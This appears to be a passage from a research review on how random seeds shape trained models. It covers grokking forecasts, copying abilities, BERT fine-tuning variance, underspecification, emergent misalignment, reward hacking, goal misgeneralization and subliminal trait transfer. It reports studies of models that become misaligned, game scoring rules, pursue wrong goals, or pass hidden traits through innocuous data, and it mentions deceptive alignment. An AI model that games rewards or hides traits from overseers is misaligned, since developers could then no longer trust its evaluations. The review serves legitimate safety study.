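Grokking is a long-delayed jump from fitting the training examples to getting new ones right. It poses a similar problem, because a forecaster has to tell a run that is about to improve from one that is stuck. Howe describes a 2023 study by Notsawo and colleagues that used early oscillations in the loss to predict whether a run would grok, but not when.

Howe also tested forecasts on 466 runs that learned either modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. On the digits, a forecaster that combined several internal signals gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning, about 60% of the wait. But one of those signals was the overall size of the weights, and the forecaster stopped giving useful warning when experimenters changed the training so that weight size no longer tracked progress. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps'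 warning, although it was more prone to false alarms.

No rule kept false alarms to 5% on arithmetic. Some of the stuck runs showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before they succeeded. Barak and colleagues found hidden progress in parity learning, which shows why internal measures can help, but a network that progresses towards part of a solution may not learn the rest.

One measure that can be computed without knowledge of the task gave false alarms on new runs. It had initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it was mostly detecting which runs had received a special training procedure.

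The local learning coefficient is another measure that doesn't require knowing which circuit to look for. It describes how tightly the loss constrains the weights around their current values. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss in that neighbourhood, then for small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. With one weight w and loss w², the weight can vary by √ε in either direction, so λ = 1/2. With loss w⁴, it can vary by ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A lower value means more of the nearby weight settings give nearly the same loss.

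Changes in this coefficient can mark the stages of a network's development. According to Howe, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues used it in a 2024 study to identify stages in transformers after training had finished. To test whether it could also warn of a stage in advance, researchers would have to fix a threshold beforehand and report how early the warnings came and how often they were wrong.

### Why other copying abilities appear at scattered times

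Induction heads formed between the same two checkpoints in all five Pythia models that Howe examined. But Baherwani and colleagues found that repeated runs of small Pythia models learned to complete a repeated string of numbers at very different training steps, and some never learned to. Both findings involve copying, so the difference needs an explanation.

Abilities that appear later in training may look more random partly because the same proportional variation between seeds covers more steps. The slowest of Howe's 30 runs took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. If Pythia runs varied by the same ratio around step 700, they would form induction heads between about steps 610 and 800. All of that variation would fall between the checkpoints at 512 and 1,000, so it couldn't be seen. Around step 50,000, the same ratio would give a range of about 44,000 to 57,000, and the scatter would be obvious.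 This difference in scale can't explain the runs that never learned the task.

The tests also measure different things. The prefix-matching score for a model is the best score of any head, averaged over random sequences, so it rises as soon as one head matches prefixes. The number test checks whether the right answer is the model's top prediction on one prompt. Aoyama and colleagues found that top-prediction accuracy on repeated random tokens improves slightly later than the head score. Their formula for accuracy gives about 450 updates for Pythia, compared with 390 for the head score, so the difference in what the tests measure accounts for only a small delay.

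Baherwani and colleagues suggest a more likely explanation, that a model may learn how to copy all at once but learn to use copying in different contexts at different times. Repeated pairs of tokens occur throughout ordinary text, so nearly every batch pushes the model towards basic induction. Long repeated strings of numbers are much rarer, so the seed can have more effect on when, or whether, a model learns to copy them.

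Baherwani and colleagues' patching experiment complicates this account. In one model, the two most important heads began attending to the previous token and to the number to copy only when the ability appeared, as a newly formed induction circuit would. The model either had older induction heads that didn't work on this prompt or had lost its older ones. Small models can lose induction heads. Howe found that the best prefix-matching score in the 70-million-parameter Pythia fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time the model had trained on 67 billion tokens.

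Researchers could help settle this by measuring prefix matching on both random tokens and strings of numbers at every checkpoint of the repeated Pythia runs. If the random-token score rises early in every run while the number score rises at scattered times, the seed mainly affects where a model applies copying. If both scores rise late in the runs that learn the number task late, the formation of induction heads is less predictable than the formula suggests.

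## Whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning give the same behaviour each time

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards the model's good answers and training makes rewarded answers more likely. When repeated runs of these later stages start from the same pretrained weights, the resulting models usually agree on ordinary test questions but can still behave very differently in unfamiliar situations.

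### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs. All 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on another 526.

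McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. A model using this shortcut would conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, where guessing gives 50%. On all the pairs where word overlap is misleading, it ranged from 5% to 55%. The runs were fairly consistent on the test's five other main categories.

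The 100 models also seem to form two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Juneja and colleagues, who compared the models' accuracy on the misleading pairs with the loss barriers between the models. The models that handled word order better were in one basin, and those that relied on the shortcut were in another.

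Fine-tuning runs that differ only in data order can behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on pretrained image models fine-tuned to judge whether two objects are the same, with five runs per configuration that differed only in data order. In the two configurations that generalized best, most runs did well on three sets of unfamiliar images, but one run in one configuration and two in the other did much worse on all three. Five runs are too few to estimate precisely how common such failures are, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%.

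### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this problem a name. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data of the kind it trained on. If R(f) is the expected loss of model f on such data, these models form a set

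F* = {f : R(f) ≤ R_min + ε},

where R_min is the lowest achievable loss and ε is a small margin. Ordinary testing measures only R, so it accepts every model in F*, and the seed can determine which one the developer gets. A deceptively aligned model would be an extreme case, because by hypothesis it does as well as an aligned one on everything the trainers measure.

Some defects come from the training data and appear in every run. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink helped predict the labels in the training data, so any model that scored as well as possible would use it, and retraining wouldn't help. A defect that comes from underspecification appears in only some runs, so repeating the training can help a developer tell which kind of problem they have.

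In one study, researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a model to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, using pictures from four types of camera. The copies differed only in the random weights set at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on a fifth type of camera, absent from the training pictures, than on the standard test. For two of the copies, the researchers also compared how closely the predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two copies were nearly identical in this respect on each of the four training cameras but clearly different on the fifth.

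Choosing the run with the best task score doesn't solve this. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained five large BERT models and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. Task scores ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. They also measured how strongly each model's association of occupations with men or women correlated with employment statistics, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. The rank correlation between this gender measure and the task score was only 0.21.

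Anyone who wants to repeat only fine-tuning, the cheaper stage, has reason to ask how much of this variation comes from pretraining. The variance ratios that D'Amour and colleagues report can be used to estimate that the pretraining seed accounts for about 30% of the variance in this gender measure and about 16% of the variance on the test that McCoy and colleagues used. The rest arose in fine-tuning. Both estimates are rough because there were only five pretraining runs.

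### Emergent misalignment

Some of the behaviour that varies in this way matters for safety. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They used LoRA, a common method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

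One study tested 12 models with two seeds each. For each model and seed, one version was trained on insecure code and another on secure code. Both versions completed each of 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The effect of the insecure code was measured as the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's. Only two of the models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds, and three more did with only one seed.

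| Model | Parameters | Effect with seed 100 | Effect with seed 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The split into consistent and inconsistent models depends partly on the significance test. Llama's effect of 0.99 was not counted as significant, but Qwen's 1.02 was. The effect sizes are more informative. In three of the five models, the larger effect was at least 1.7 times the smaller. All five models showed a larger effect with seed 200. By chance, the same seed would give the larger effect in all five one time in 16, but seed 200 may have put the training examples in a more harmful order for every model.

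The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. In runs of about 40 training steps, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint before a significant effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was step 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. They recommend stopping training early, once the model has learned the task but before it becomes misaligned. However, a stopping point chosen from one run could be too late for the next.

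In two models, the seed also affected whether scores on a separate truthfulness test fell before or after the model learned the coding task. Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the task before its truthfulness declined with seed 200, but with seed 100 its truthfulness had declined by step 12, before it had made measurable progress on the task. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed a similar contrast, with the seeds reversed.

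The choice of data can matter more than the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. This is less surprising than the result with code, because medical advice is much closer to the questions in the alignment test. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports fairly similar rates of misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad advice about medicine (26.8%), finance (34.5%) and sports (27.3%).

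Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found more consistency when they varied the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Such a pair would suggest that training can reach a safer solution that fits the data equally well. The differences were small and shrank as the number of test answers grew, as expected from sampling noise. Changing the schedule differs from changing the seed, but it might move a run into a safer basin if one were easy to reach.

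They could also partly forecast which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning on data known to cause misalignment. They recorded the model's internal activity on each test question before fine-tuning, and used it to predict the alignment score of the answer afterwards. The predictions explained 20 to 50% of the variance in scores between questions.

The same fine-tuning can have opposite effects depending on the state of the model beforehand. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports results from applying the same insecure-code fine-tuning to many pretraining checkpoints. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on. If neighbouring checkpoints of one run can differ in this way, separately pretrained models may too.

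Some apparent effects of a model's training history have simpler explanations, such as differences in answer length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. The model stopped giving misaligned answers after only 40 examples of good advice, and the second round of bad advice seemed to have no effect, which looked like strong path dependence. But the good answers in the data were much longer than the bad ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. A sudden turn in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, appeared in the first round of training but not in the later ones.

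### Reward hacking and unintended goals

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring rule, for example by writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which models that learned to reward hack on harmless tasks also became more broadly misaligned.

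*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether first training the model on synthetic documents prevents this spread, and concludes that it doesn't. The experiments include four or five reinforcement-learning runs per condition, and one analysis gives each run a single score. Scoring by run matters because thousands of answers from five models are still evidence about only five runs.

With five runs in each of two conditions, there are 252 ways to divide the ten scores into two groups of five, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. The models trained on documents differed from two groups of models given instructions in their prompts, with p = 0.008 in both comparisons, so the scores did not overlap. Without one of the misalignment tests, the p-values rise to 0.016 and 0.024, so there was some overlap. A difference between conditions can be clear even with few runs if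 it is large compared with the spread between seeds.

A model can also learn an unintended goal even when the scoring rule has no flaw, as in the game where an agent learned to go right instead of getting the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines this failure as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new situation but using them for the wrong goal. In the paper's experiments, more varied training levels reduced the problem.

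Suppose that the right and wrong goals lead to the same actions in 98% of training levels and earn 1 point in each. In the other 2%, the right goal earns 1 point and the wrong one earns 0, so an agent with the wrong goal averages 0.98. Training that stops within 0.03 of the best possible average is underspecified, because it could produce either agent, and the seed could determine which one results.

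*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging an agent by the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. In this example, an agent with the wrong goal falls a whole point short on such a level, so it does clearly worse under the new objective. The paper proves a general result of this kind and finds that existing methods based on the idea resist goal misgeneralization better, although they don't always find the agent with the smallest worst-case shortfall. The method also needs training levels in which the two goals conflict, and a developer may not have thought of them.

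### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to improve a model's reasoning, and researchers usually measure the result on mathematics and programming problems. The same trained model's score varies from one test to the next because the model chooses its words partly at random. Training the model again with a new seed adds further variation.

Scores can vary widely even when the same finished model is tested again. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine finished models 20 times each. Scores varied by up to 15 percentage points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions. Running one model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points. They then retested published models under uniform conditions. Most of the reinforcement-learning variants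 of one 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no statistically significant improvement over the original. An exception was DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original.

Several newer papers repeat the training itself, usually with three seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeats it for programming at two model sizes, *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) for mathematics, and *DAGent* (2026) for an agent that searches for information. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) for reasoning in Greek. The standard deviations for mathematics in this table are calculated from the published scores.

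| Paper | What the model learned | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | programming, 32 billion parameters | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | programming, 7 billion parameters | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | mathematics, average of six tests | 0.4 |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | mathematics, AIME 2024 only | 1.2 |
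| *DAGent* | searching for information, 8 billion parameters | less than 1.6 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | reasoning in Greek, 35 billion parameters | 4.4 |

Most of these standard deviations are small, but three runs are too few to estimate any of them precisely. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be between half and six times the measured value. An occasional bad run could also easily be absent from such a small sample.

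In the Greek experiment, two seeds scored 76.2% and 76.4%, but the third scored 68.7%. That gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the paper. In the third run, the model failed to give its answer on the requested line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so formatting probably explains much of the gap. As in the Qwen experiment by Zhao and colleagues, one habit that only some runs acquire can affect a large share of the questions.

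When two methods perform similarly, the random seed can change which one looks better. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a standard reinforcement-learning method with a modified one on AIME problems, using three seeds. On the first attempt, the modified method did better with the seed used in the main experiment (8.6% against 7.6%) but slightly worse with the other two. With 256 attempts at each problem, it did better with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

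The number of runs needed for a reliable comparison follows from the standard deviation σ between seeds. To detect a true difference Δ, each method needs about

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

runs. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that a 2-point gain requires about a hundred runs at its own measured variance, which under these conventions implies a σ of about 5 points. If σ were 1 point, as for several of the models in the table, four runs would be enough.

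### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The effect of fine-tuning data sometimes depends on the exact weights the model starts from. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. In the procedure, as summarized in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model prompted to be obsessed with cats continues lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model then trains on these numbers, which contain no references to cats. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

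Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed only when teacher and student shared the same starting weights. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose both begin with weights θ₀, and slight fine-tuning has moved the teacher to θ₀ + δ. On the lists of numbers, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to copy the teacher by reducing the squared error, its first step is

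Δθ = ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is δ·Δθ = η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the subject of the data. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and nothing ties its step to δ.

The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't guarantee that the student acquires any particular trait. The effect may also depend on the training method, since *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training can also strengthen traits related to the teacher's, and that these traits become more distinct from each other as training continues.

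Two models with the same configuration but different pretraining seeds could therefore respond differently to the same fine-tuning data. If one of them generated the data, fine-tuning on it could transfer that model's traits to its copies but not to the other model. Inspecting the text would not reveal this difference, because the text is the same for both models.

### When there is only one trained model

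Many studies of safety-relevant behaviour train one model per condition and test it many times. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) explains that testing a model on more examples takes little compute compared with training another. Most of its results come from a single model, though it also repeats the last stage of fine-tuning for one set of 12-billion-parameter models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and dataset without repeated seeds, because repeating them would have taken much more compute. Its margins of error therefore leave out variation between fine-tuning runs. It finds no clear relationship between model size and emergent misalignment, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. Without repeats, it's hard to tell how much of the disagreement is noise.

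More test questions can't make up for missing runs. If researchers train R models and test each one m times, the variance of their average result is

σ²_run/R + σ²_test/(Rm).

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. One model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after medical training, and another did so 34.5% of the time after financial training, with each rate based on 1,344 answers. If the answers were independent, the 7.7-point difference would be more than four times its standard error. But if retraining with another seed typically moved each rate by 5 points, two runs on the same data would differ by at least 7.7 points about 28% of the time.

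Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models with up to 671 billion parameters using different seeds, but every run of a given model started from the same pretrained weights. Their experiments therefore can't show whether a model of that size would be equally susceptible if it were pretrained again.

A developer who tests a finished model before release learns about that model, which is what the release decision requires. But if the developer finds a problem, changes the training recipe and trains again, the new model may lack the problem only by chance. Suppose 30% of runs acquire some harmful tendency and the change has no effect on it. The new model will still be free of the tendency 70% of the time, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the change worked.
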